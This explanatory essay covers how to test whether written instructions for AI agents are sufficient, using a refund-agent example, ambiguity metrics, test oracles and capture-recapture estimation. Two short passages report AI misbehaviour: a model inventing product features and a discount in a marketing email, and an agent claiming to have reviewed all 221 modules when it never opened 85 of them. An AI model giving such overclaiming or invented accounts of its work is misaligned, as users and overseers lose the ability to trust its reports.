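# Testing whether written instructions for AI agents are sufficient without their author

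## What it means for instructions to be sufficient without their author

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing files, sending email or paying out money. This software, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, connects the model to tools and keeps it working until the task ends.

People steer agents mostly by writing to them. A developer writes a *system prompt*, which the model receives at the start of every session. A *specification* describes what a finished product, usually a piece of software, must do. A *task instruction* asks for one job. A *skill file*, usually named SKILL.md, holds reusable guidance that an agent loads when a job needs it. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* contrasts such files with prompts, which serve one-off tasks. According to Anthropic, the system prompt includes a skill's name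 and description from startup, but the agent opens any extra files in the skill only when it chooses to.

The *author* is whoever writes the text and knows the intended result. The author can be a model, as when a lead agent hands part of its job to another agent. The *follower* is the person or model that carries out the text, using only the text and the working environment. An end user who dislikes an answer can send another message, but a developer's prompt has to work for many customers and situations. For this reason, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, consider unstated requirements a far more serious problem for developers than for end users.

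Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent on one line, "refund late orders and escalate large refunds", where escalating means handing the case to a supervisor instead of paying. The manager who wrote the line left out three things she knows. An order is late if it arrives more than three days after the promised date, a refund is large if it is above $200, and nobody may refund an order that is under fraud review. A new clerk would learn all this in the first week, but the agent starts with just the line, the order database and a payment tool. If it guesses, it pays out money and the log shows a closed case. A *silent gap* is a gap in the instructions that whoever follows them fills by guessing, so that the work looks finished and nobody asks about it.

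### Sufficient for whom, where and for what

Instructions are *sufficient* when a stated kind of follower, in a stated environment, does what the author intended without asking the author. Calling a text "complete" is meaningless without specifying the follower, the environment and the author's intent. The manager's line may be enough for a clerk with ten years in the shop. It may be closer to enough for a newcomer if the database has a column marking late orders by the shop's own rule. And if the manager would accept any sensible cut-off for lateness, leaving it out does no harm.

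Whether an instruction is clear enough depends on the context in which it is read. Requirements engineers, who write down what software must do before others build it, reached this view some time ago. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, call a requirement ambiguous if it has several interpretations despite the reader's knowledge of the context. Their example is "Generate a dial tone", which is clear within one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system, because national standards for dial tones conflict. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about requests to agents, which can be underspecified in one context and well specified in another that adds constraints.

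Researchers can measure how much the follower contributes. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used lists of written principles to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. In one procedure, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model judged each principle separately and the majority won. With the same principles, the two procedures picked the same answer only 73% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Different models applying the same principle also agreed on 73% of verdicts, compared with 81% for a model compared with itself. Judging which answer people prefer is more subjective than deciding whether to pay a refund, so nobody should assume the 73% holds for refund agents. But Clifford and colleagues conclude that one has to evaluate the principles together with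 whatever executes them, and this applies equally to the manager's line.

An agent can also meet requirements that the author left out, then stop meeting them when its model is updated. Yang, Shi and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a job, and checked the outputs against the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did much better with formatting habits (70.7%) than with requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as the manager's fraud rule. When OpenAI moved GPT-4o from its May 2024 version to its August 2024 version, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unasked. A prompt whose author relied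 on that habit could therefore become insufficient without being edited.

Patent law has long defined the reader for whom a description must be sufficient. An inventor receives exclusive rights in return for a public description, and the US statute, quoted in USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, requires that description to be full and clear enough to enable "any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. This person is a legal fiction with the ordinary knowledge of the field. Under USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, guidance for American patent examiners, a patent need not teach what is well known in the field and preferably omits it, and the reader may have to experiment a little, so long as the experimentation is not "undue". In European case law, the reader is assumed to know what is in textbooks but not the secret know-how of individual manufacturers,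 according to EPO's *Knowledge of skilled person relevant for assessing sufficiency of disclosure*. In a case about an absorbent article, the board of appeal found the patent insufficient because it gave no method for measuring absorption capacity. Even for the method the patent's owner favoured, the patent did not state what pressure to apply.

The comparison has limits. A court can hold its imaginary reader fixed, whereas the model following a system prompt changes whenever a developer switches models. And a skilled chemist may try several temperatures before one works, but nobody wants a refund agent to experiment that way with payments.

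### Gaps and other faults

A *gap* is something the intended result depends on that the text omits or leaves open. Several other faults produce the same bad refund but need a different fix.

One is a false statement. If the manager writes that refunds are large above $2,000 when she means $200, the text is definite, and a follower who obeys it will pay a $1,500 refund without hesitation. A reader skilled in the art may correct a patent's errors from general knowledge, but an agent can correct this error only if something else in its environment contradicts the figure.

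Instructions can also conflict. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, has a "Chain of Command" at its core. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The framework also covers how a model should handle underspecified instructions, particularly when it works as an agent and has to fill in details itself. The two problems overlap. If the manager tells the agent both to close every complaint within an hour and to wait for a supervisor on large refunds, each order is clear, but she has left out which one takes priority. Clifford and colleagues find this omission in any flat list of principles.

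A follower can also disobey instructions that are clear. Adding text to close gaps can make disobedience worse. In experiments by Yang, Shi and colleagues, accuracy on *stated* requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts grew from one requirement to nineteen. An author who responds to every bad result by adding a rule may therefore be fixing the wrong problem.

### Ambiguous or missing; goal, context or constraint

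Information is *ambiguous* when the text has at least two reasonable readings that lead to different results. It is *missing* when it is nowhere the follower can find it. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, classifies information both by this distinction and by its purpose. *Goal* information specifies the final state, the deliverable and what counts as done. *Context* information identifies the entities, inputs and operational details needed for the work. *Constraint* information covers permitted actions, access and approval rules, and things the agent must leave intact. The manager's three omissions are classified as follows.

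| What the manager knows | Form | Kind | An order that exposes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late means more than three days after the promised date | ambiguous | context (which orders the task covers) | arrives two days after the promised date |
| Large means above $200 | ambiguous | constraint (when the agent needs approval) | late, worth $150 |
| Nobody may refund an order under fraud review | missing | constraint (a forbidden action) | late, worth $40, under fraud review |

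The line has no goal gap as long as "refund" can only mean returning the money, but it would have one in a shop that also gives store credit.

The labels are partly a matter of convention. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for agents, classifies undefined thresholds and filters as constraints, so "late" would move to that category. "Late" and "large" are also vague rather than ambiguous in the textbook sense. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms such as "tall", which have one meaning but no exact boundary. Its example of an ambiguous term is "harmful", which may refer to bodies, feelings or reputations. An agent must either pay or not pay, however, so each possible cut-off for "late" is a separate reading, and the word is therefore ambiguous in the sense used here.

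Missing information is harder to recognise from the text. Pu and colleagues create *seeded omissions* by deliberately removing a needed statement from a good task, then run agents on what is left. Some omissions turn out to be benign because the agents infer the lost detail. Others leave a different but valid task. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its last part, it becomes a request for all users, and a reader cannot tell from the text that anything is missing. The manager's line has the same problem, because without the fraud rule it is a sensible instruction for a shop that has no fraud reviews.

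Huang and colleagues score *completion* (whether the agent finished the task) separately from *compliance* (whether it kept to the constraints while doing so), and they hold the agent to constraints that its instructions never mentioned. This is the right way to judge the instructions, though it would be an unfair way to judge the agent. An agent that refunds the $40 order under fraud review has completed its task but broken a rule, and the fault lies with the line it worked from.

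### A formal test of ambiguity

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, a study of code that models write from unclear requirements, give the definition of ambiguity a precise form. Take all the plausible readings of a requirement. Write I(x) for the output that reading I calls for when the input is x. The requirement is ambiguous only if there are two plausible readings I and I′ and some input x such that

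I(x) ≠ I′(x).

In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. A programmer could take this to mean dropping every number that repeats, which turns 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 into 1, 3, 5, or keeping the first copy of each, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The two programs return the same result for any list without repeats, so a tester who tried only such lists would not see the ambiguity.

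Two readings of an instruction can differ on very few inputs. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes hemodialysis machine requirements that set thresholds for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min". Automatic translations of these two requirements into logic disagreed only at exactly 200, a value that a solver found. A tester choosing flow rates by hand could easily miss it. For the manager's "late", let I count any delivery after the promised date and let I′ allow three days' grace. An order that arrives ten days late gets a refund under both readings, but one that arrives two days late gets a refund only under I.

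Which readings of an instruction are "plausible" depends on the reader. Kamsties and colleagues retell the case of a rule to shut off pumps if the water in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level varies continually, so the rule could refer to the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum over those seconds. The software engineers took the minimum without noticing that there was a choice, though the root mean square would have been the standard reading in many other branches of engineering. Under the minimum reading, large, rapid waves can keep the pumps running when the water is dangerously high.

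Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, accept this dependence and score a rule's ambiguity for a chosen set of cases and readers. Each reader judges whether the rule permits a case, from 0 (no) through 0.5 (cannot tell) to 1 (yes). If m is the average judgement, the rule's ambiguity for that case is 4m(1 − m), and its score is the average over all cases. If four readers judge the order that arrives two days late, and two are sure the line permits a refund while two are sure it doesn't, m is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1, the maximum. The ambiguity is also 1 if all four cannot tell. The formula splits into two terms that distinguish these situations, which matters to an author because readers who cannot tell may ask, while readers who are sure will act.

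The same four readers, who know only the line, all say that it permits a refund for the $40 order under fraud review, so the score is 0. The formal test gives the same verdict, because every plausible reading of "late" and "large" allows the refund if the order is late enough. The test detects ambiguity in the text, but the fraud rule is missing from the text altogether. (A careful reader might hesitate if the order record carries a visible fraud flag, so the environment matters here too.) Followers have a *shared reading* when they fill a gap in the same way, so that comparing them does not reveal it. Catching the error then requires an *answer key*, an independent statement of the intended result that can be compared with what the followers did.

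### The fresh-reader test

The manager can't easily check her own line because she reads it with the missing facts already in mind. The usual remedy is a *fresh-reader test*, in which somebody gives the text alone to a follower who took no part in writing it and observes the result. In one version, several stakeholders each interpret the requirements and someone compares their answers. Kamsties and colleagues rated this version the most effective way to spot ambiguity, but practical only for small sets of requirements.

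For AI, the advice now comes from model developers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, asks prompt writers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on their norms and workflows. Its "key test" is to give the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the job and have them try to follow it: "If they'd be confused, Claude will be too." The 2025 wording, which Anthropic called the golden rule of clear prompting, said only that Claude would "likely" be confused.

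The examples that accompanied the golden rule suggest that confusion may be the wrong thing to watch for. When a prompt asked for a marketing email about "our new AcmeCloud features" without listing any, Claude made up the features and a 20% discount without appearing confused. A colleague would probably have asked which features to include. Another task was to anonymise customer feedback, and even the prompt that Anthropic offered as the clear version had a gap, though few readers would have been confused by it. It gave rules for customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers but not for staff names, and Claude invented the label CUSTOMER_SERVICE_001 for a support representative.

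A colleague testing the refund line could raise a false alarm or miss a real gap. Someone from outside the shop may well ask how late an order must be to count as late, which could be a false alarm if the agent's database already marks late orders. That person has no reason to ask about fraud reviews. A colleague from inside the shop knows the fraud rule, would apply it without thinking, and would report that the line is fine. Some teams now use a fresh model as the tester, which removes one difference between the tester and the agent, but the fresh model doesn't know the fraud rule either. Anthropic's advice therefore assumes both that a colleague's confusion reliably predicts the model's and that a colleague's lack of confusion is a sign that the instructions are safe. These are empirical claims that need separate evidence.

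## What a follower's success or failure can show

A fresh-reader test exposes a gap only if four things happen in the same run:

1. A test case reaches the gap, so that the right result for that case depends on what the text omits or leaves open.
2. The follower lacks the author's knowledge of the point.
3. The follower asks about it, or does something the author did not intend.
4. Somebody notices the question or the wrong result.

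Software testers use a similar chain to explain how a faulty program can pass its tests. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) illustrate it in *Ripples of a Mutation* with a subscription account that has 10 in its wallet. The program charges the monthly fee of 10, then switches the membership off because of one wrong comparison sign. The test checks only that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty, so it passes even though the customer has paid and is not a member.

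Du and colleagues planted more than 40,000 small faults in ten open-source projects and ran the projects' own tests. When a test ran the faulty code, the fault usually corrupted some data (64.3% to 94.1% of the time), and the corruption usually lasted until the test ended (84.9% to 92.6%). But the tests often didn't check the corrupted data. Checking it could have caught between 18.5% and 89.4% of the faults the tests missed. Tests of written instructions can miss faults in the same ways, and a follower can also hide a fault by repairing it from its own knowledge.

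### How each condition can fail

Suppose one order in fifty at the manager's shop is under fraud review, and she tests her refund line on twenty recent orders drawn at random. (All figures about the shop are illustrative.) The chance that none of the twenty is under review is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. So about two times in three, the fraud rule she forgot applies to none of the test orders. Its absence then causes no follower to make a mistake, and she doesn't learn that it is missing. She would need 149 orders for a 95% chance of including at least one under review.

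Choosing orders deliberately takes much less testing, since a single order under fraud review is enough. But the manager will choose one only if she thinks of fraud reviews, and if she had thought of them, she would probably have written the rule down. A colleague can avoid this problem without knowing the rule, by going through the fields in the order database and making sure that every value occurs in some test order. This works if the database has a field for fraud reviews, but not if the fraud team keeps its list in a separate spreadsheet.

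The follower may also know more than the deployed agent will. An experienced clerk is the obvious example, but the test setup can also supply extra knowledge. The test environment may contain an old policy manual that the deployed agent will never see. If the harness carries over notes from the session in which the manager drafted the instruction, a model in a new session still has information from outside the instruction. A manager sitting beside the follower may also reveal an answer by frowning.

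A follower who lacks the knowledge can still produce the right result. For example, whether the agent should refund a $150 order that arrived ten days late depends on what "large" means. A follower who thinks it means above $500 will pay the refund, as the manager would, and the misunderstanding changes the result only for orders between $200 and $500. Similarly, a nervous follower who escalates anything unusual may withhold the refund on the order under fraud review without knowing that a rule forbids it.

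Finally, a wrong result may pass unnoticed. If a follower refunds the $40 order under fraud review, the log shows a late order, a small amount and a closed case. A manager who checks only those entries won't see that the order was under review, and this check has the same flaw as the test that ignored the membership. A model's question may also go unnoticed if it appears in the middle of a long transcript that nobody reads, or if the harness automatically answers every question by telling the model to use its best judgement.

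### Failures without a gap, successes with one

When a follower refunds a $900 order without escalating it, there are at least three possible explanations. The follower may have guessed a high threshold for "large", it may have lost track of the second half of the instruction, or the escalation tool may have been broken. Only the first suggests a gap in the instructions.

To tell whether the failure came from a gap in the instructions or from the follower or harness, the manager can add the sentence "large means above $200" and run the same follower on the same order again, several times with the sentence and several times without. She needs repeated runs because a model's behaviour varies between them. If the follower pays wrongly in four runs out of ten without the sentence and in none with it, it probably needed the sentence. If it pays wrongly in four out of ten either way, the fault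 lies in the follower or the harness. She should add one sentence at a time, since longer prompts can lead models to neglect requirements.

Giving the original line to a more capable follower is a weaker check. If the second follower escalates the order, the manager cannot tell whether it read more carefully or happened to guess a threshold below $900. A weak follower's failure still matters if she plans to deploy that follower. She then has to change the model or the harness, and more explanation in the text won't help.

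One confirmed failure shows that the line is insufficient for that follower in that environment, but successes cover only the cases that somebody tried. Successes on a random sample can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the manager draws 60 orders at random, finds no wrong result and can be trusted to recognise one, she can be 95% confident that the agent mishandles fewer than about 5% of such orders. At 10,000 orders a month, that could still mean nearly 500 mistakes. The limit holds only while the mix of orders, the model and the database stay as they were during the test.

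### Who holds the answer key

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a wrong result from a right one. Software testers call whatever makes that judgement a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle may be *unsound*, meaning it accepts some wrong results, or *incomplete*, meaning it rejects some right ones. An answer key for the refund test that checks only whether the case is closed and the amount correct is unsound, because it accepts the refund under fraud review. One that requires the exact words "I have escalated this order" is incomplete, because it rejects a follower who escalated the order but reported it differently.

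Barr and colleagues find that where no written standard exists, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations. For instructions, that person is usually the author. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that developers can test code against a specification but can test the specification only against the user, whose intent "exists only in the user's head". Similarly, an author checking whether she forgot to include something has only her own memory to check against.

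It helps if she decides the right result for each order instead of writing general rules. A list of rules will probably omit whatever the original line omitted, whereas seeing an order with a fraud flag may remind her of what is missing. Deciding before she sees what the followers did also keeps her from accepting a plausible result that she would not have chosen.

Experts who write answer keys leave gaps in them as well. One of Lahiri's examples is a formal specification for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automated check found a gap. The specification required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none repeat, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A key can also be incomplete when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial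 Agent Evaluation* (2026), the researchers planted rule violations in records of agents' work. They later discovered that some records contained two true violations where the key listed one, so they had been marking reviewers down for correct findings. For their new tasks, they required a separately written checking program to agree with the key on the full list of violations.

An author's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask for her judgement where it will settle something. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that does this for code. Given the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user about those. For example, it asks whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional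 developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method applies easily to the refund line. If followers disagree about an order that is two days late, the manager can settle it in seconds.

This does not help with the fraud rule, on which the followers agree. For missing facts, the answer key has to come from someone or something with different knowledge. The fraud team could review the test refunds, or the manager could give the followers last year's orders and compare their decisions with those of clerks who knew the rule. A $40 refund that a clerk refused and every follower paid would stand out. Clerks also make mistakes, so she should treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, similarly describes oracles in general as useful aids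 to a decision that sometimes point to the wrong one.

### How much each further follower adds

Let p be the chance that one follower exposes a particular gap. The chance that the follower misses it is 1 − p. If n followers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For example, if p is 0.3 and there are five followers, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, uses the same formula to calculate that if two independent AI reviewers each catch a defect 55% of the time, at least one of them will catch it about 80% of the time.

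The formula applies to one gap at a time, and using an average for p makes a test look better than it is. Suppose a text has some gaps that each follower exposes with probability 0.6 and an equal number that no follower exposes. The average is 0.3, as before, but five followers will find only about 49% of the gaps.

Independence is the other weak point, because copies of one model, or people with the same training, may have a shared reading. Let c be the probability that they do, so that the gap stays hidden. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, they work independently and each exposes the gap with probability q. The chance of exposing it becomes

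(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

In a second illustration, c = 0.4 and q = 0.5. A single follower exposes the gap with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as in the first illustration, so testing followers one at a time could not distinguish the two situations. The difference between them appears as followers are added.

| Followers | Independent (p = 0.3) | With shared readings (c = 0.4, q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
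| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |

Adding followers cannot raise the chance above 1 − c, which is 0.6 here. Only experiments can determine how large c is in practice, for copies of one model or for models from different companies.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared error in the search for software vulnerabilities. Ten AI reviewers all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. This was a false alarm rather than a missed gap, but an eleventh reviewer of the same kind would probably not have helped.

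The ceiling applies to a manager who waits for followers to ask or disagree. If she has a good answer key and a test order that reaches the gap, a shared wrong reading makes every follower fail, so one follower is enough to expose it. If the shared reading is the one she intended, nothing goes wrong until she switches to a follower who reads the line differently. After the first few followers, improving the answer key usually helps more than adding followers.

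The manager can also vary the test orders, which followers share as well. In the example of twenty random orders, the chance that any of them is under fraud review was about 33%, so the chance of exposing the missing rule can't be higher than that, however many followers work through the same twenty. If five followers each get their own twenty orders, the chance that at least one of them meets a fraud review rises to 87%. But the manager can then no longer compare their results on the same order.

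### Estimating what a test missed

After a test finds some gaps, the author wants to know how many are left. Software engineers borrowed two ways of estimating this from biologists who count animals. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting known errors in a program and counting how many testers find, and M. Hyman with the alternative of comparing two people's findings. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the two-person version to a 1973 report by S. L. Basin and credit Eick and colleagues with first applying it to inspections, in which several people separately check a document for defects.

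For instructions, the equivalent of a planted error is a seeded omission, a needed statement that the author deliberately removes. Suppose an author removes ten such statements, and the followers notice six of the omissions along with nine real gaps. If they found the same share of real gaps as of seeded omissions, 60%, then the text has about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real gaps, and about six have not been noticed.

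With so few seeds, the estimate is rough. Finding six out of ten is consistent with a true discovery rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real gaps between 10 and 34. The 1977 report illustrates this with a program that has 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. A tester who finds 25 errors, five of them planted, would estimate exactly 80 real errors. If six of the 25 were planted, the estimate would be 63, and if four were, it would be 105.

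The method also assumes that seeds and real gaps are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. The same is probably true of instructions, because an author can remove only what she has written, and she writes what she is aware of knowing. The manager could delete a sentence about the $200 limit to see whether anyone notices, but she could not delete the fraud rule because it was never in the text. If followers notice 60% of the seeds but only 30% of the real gaps, then finding nine real gaps means there are 30 in total, not the 15 that the method would estimate.

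Other errors make the discovery rate too low and the estimate too high. This happens if the author counts an omission as missed when the followers filled it in correctly. She should therefore check that each deletion changes the correct result of at least one test case for someone who has only the shortened text. Planting many seeds at once may also be unwise when the tester is a model that reads the text and lists its defects. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found that language models detect a single vulnerability in a file almost perfectly but miss far more when a file contains several. In the study of financial agents, AI reviewers facing two violations reported exactly one of them in 62% to 100% of tasks.

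Even when the estimate is too rough to use, seeded defects are a good check on a reader who reports that all is well. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a code base and told its user it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The claim was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and it missed two of the four defects the researchers had planted.

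*Capture-recapture*, the two-person method, needs no seeds. Suppose one tester finds 12 gaps, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's gaps. If she found half of all the gaps, her 10 imply a total of 20. Between them the testers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so four remain. In general, with n₁ and n₂ findings and m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

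The two testers need not be equally good. If they find shares a and b of the N gaps, their lists should have about aN and bN entries, with about abN in common. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of shared entries therefore gives an estimate of N without knowing a or b. But the testers must work separately on the same text, and a gap found by one must not be more likely to be found by the other. Somebody also has to decide correctly when two differently worded complaints describe the same gap.

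When testers do not meet these conditions, the estimate can be too high or too low, as the 1977 report explains. If they look for different things, few of their findings overlap and the estimate is too high. An accountant who checks only money limits and a lawyer who checks only prohibitions might have just one gap in common, and the formula would then give 120. If some gaps are hard for everybody to find, both testers find mostly the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. For example, if a text has 30 gaps, 15 that each tester finds 80% of the time and 15 that each finds 20% of the time, the testers will typically list 15 each with about 10 in common, and the formula will give 22 or 23.

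In the extreme case, no available tester can see a gap, and neither method accounts for it. Suppose each of the earlier examples had ten more gaps of this kind, including the fraud rule. The followers would still notice six of the ten seeds and nine real gaps, so the estimate from seeding would still be 15, when the true number was 25. The two testers would still find 12 and 10 gaps, with six in common, so their estimate would still be 20, when the true number was 30. Because the counts would be the same, the author could not detect the problem from them. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) found the same problem with computer logs. When two logs lost records to the same outages, the range estimated from them contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

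Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on documents much like instructions. Software professionals at NASA had separately inspected requirements written in ordinary language, including a 17-page description of a cash machine with 29 known defects and a 16-page description of a parking garage with 27. The defects arose while people were writing the documents, and none were planted. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, the researchers compared the estimate based on the group's findings with the known number of defects. The estimates were typically too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and the most promising one for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, versions that account for some defects being harder to find than others had typical errors of 5% to 16%.

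The version they recommend, called the jackknife, uses the number of defects that only one inspector found. Its simplest form for two testers adds half of that number to the total found. In the illustration, ten of the 16 gaps are on only one list, so the estimate is 16 + 5 = 21. The jackknife cannot account for a gap that nobody can see, because such a gap is on no list. For the same reason, the NASA results may make the method look more accurate than it is, since the "known" defects in some of the documents were those that people came across later in development.

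Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of faults, and proposed correcting it from past experience. That requires a record of earlier texts whose gaps were eventually found, which few prompt writers will have. Without one, the manager can use these estimates to decide that her line needs more work, but an estimate that no gaps remain, especially from two testers, is a poor reason to let the agent start paying refunds.

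## Studies of what authors leave out without noticing

Rereading her own line is quicker for the manager than testing it with a follower. But to find a gap by rereading, she has to judge what the line means to someone who has never heard of the three days, the $200 or the fraud reviews. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s. People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others will work out.

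### Judging what others can work out

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people pick a well-known song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. In the usual retelling, such as The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners named only three of 120 songs (2.5%), though the tappers had expected them to name about half. The listener hears only knocks, without the tune that the tapper hears in her head.

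Newton never published the study outside her dissertation, and people also tend to answer 50% when they have no idea. In *Auditory hindsight bias*, Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment that deals with the second problem. They played 78 students recordings of common words, muffled so that the consonants were hard to hear. When students heard only the muffled version, they identified 19% of the words. When they heard the clear word first, they estimated that 54% of their peers would recognise the muffled one without that help. The researchers then used less muffled words, which a new group identified 49% of the time. Estimates from people who knew the words rose to 78%, so people adjusted for difficulty but their estimates were still far too high.

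In the first experiment, students who had struggled with muffled words themselves just before making their estimates guessed 51% on average, compared with 58% for students who estimated first. An author who has recently been confused by someone else's prompt may therefore be only slightly better at judging her own.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave the bias its name, which they credit to Robin Hogarth. They showed 51 business students reports on eight real companies, written in early 1980, and asked for predictions of each company's 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, then guessed what the first group had predicted on average. Write u for the first group's average prediction, k for the actual earnings and g for an informed student's guess at u. The strength of the bias is

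w = (g − u) / (k − u).

If the first group predicted $3.00 a share, the company earned $4.00 and an informed student guesses that the group predicted $3.40, then w is 0.4. A value of 0 means the student has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and 1 means the student assumes everyone had it. On average, informed students' guesses were biased toward the actual earnings. Students who had not seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's average without systematic error, so the knowledge itself caused the bias.

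Camerer and colleagues suggest how this could happen. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. The remark looks like an obvious clue to readers who know this, but like one remark among many to anyone else. In the same way, the manager sees "late" as a clear reference to the three-day rule.

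Pamela Hinds (1999) studied a judgement closer to an author's. She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for a complex task, such as learning to use a cellphone. In two studies, the most expert people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time. Her results suggest that people with intermediate experience may predict best. If that holds for instructions, a clerk in her second month would judge the refund line better than one with ten years in the shop.

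### Warnings, money and feedback

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. Bernstein and colleagues explained it to seven students and asked them to avoid it, but the students still estimated that 48% of their peers would recognise the muffled words. Ten other students recognised 9% of them. The groups were tiny, but the paper cites earlier studies in which warnings also failed. Hinds tried techniques meant to correct experts' underestimates, and the experts resisted those too.

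Money and feedback didn't remove the bias in the earnings study either. Camerer and colleagues offered 32 students a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer, and the students were still biased. The 13 who were also told the right answer after each company were no less biased than the 19 who got no feedback. The bias did fall by about half when informed students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased and were somewhat more active, so the others could learn from them. A meeting in which several informed colleagues review a prompt might help in a similar way, but about half of the bias remained even among traders with money at stake.

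Asking a colleague who knows the intended meaning but didn't write the text may also help a little. In experiments by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002), speakers tried to convey one meaning of ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a ...", and most overestimated how well listeners understood them. A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle "hears" a pause after "woman" that the listener does not, according to *All research*, a University of Chicago summary of the laboratory's work. People who knew the intended meaning but only listened to recordings did not systematically overestimate listeners' understanding, the University of Chicago Chronicle reported. This conflicts with the other experiments, where participants were biased even though they had not produced the muffled words or the company reports. Perhaps hearing someone else say an ambiguous sentence makes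 it easier to notice the other reading. Asking a colleague would not help with the fraud rule, because someone at the shop who knew the rule would supply it without thinking.

Keysar's listeners were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood. An author who relies on readers' questions to reveal misunderstandings will therefore miss many that she did not foresee.

### Predicting where readers will have trouble

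Researchers in the Netherlands tested how well experts predict the problems readers have with real documents. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), Menno de Jong and Leo Lentz asked 15 technical writers to predict readers' problems with a public information brochure and tested the brochure on 30 people from its intended audience. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the readers' problems, named many others that readers did not report, and rarely agreed with one another. In *The evaluation of text quality* (1997), Lentz and De Jong repeated the comparison with a government brochure about alcohol and included experts on the subject and the audience. On average, these experts predicted less than 15% of the problems that readers reported.

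Other researchers have reported scores between 63% and 100%. Elling and Lentz, in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model* (2003), attribute much of the disagreement to how the studies counted correct predictions. One study credited an expert for underlining a passage that troubled readers, even if the expert had a different problem in mind. Some studies also pooled the predictions of a whole group, which raises the score considerably. In the 1997 study, each of two groups of ten experts predicted 60% to 70% of the more serious problems. An author rereading alone should expect a result closer to the individual score.

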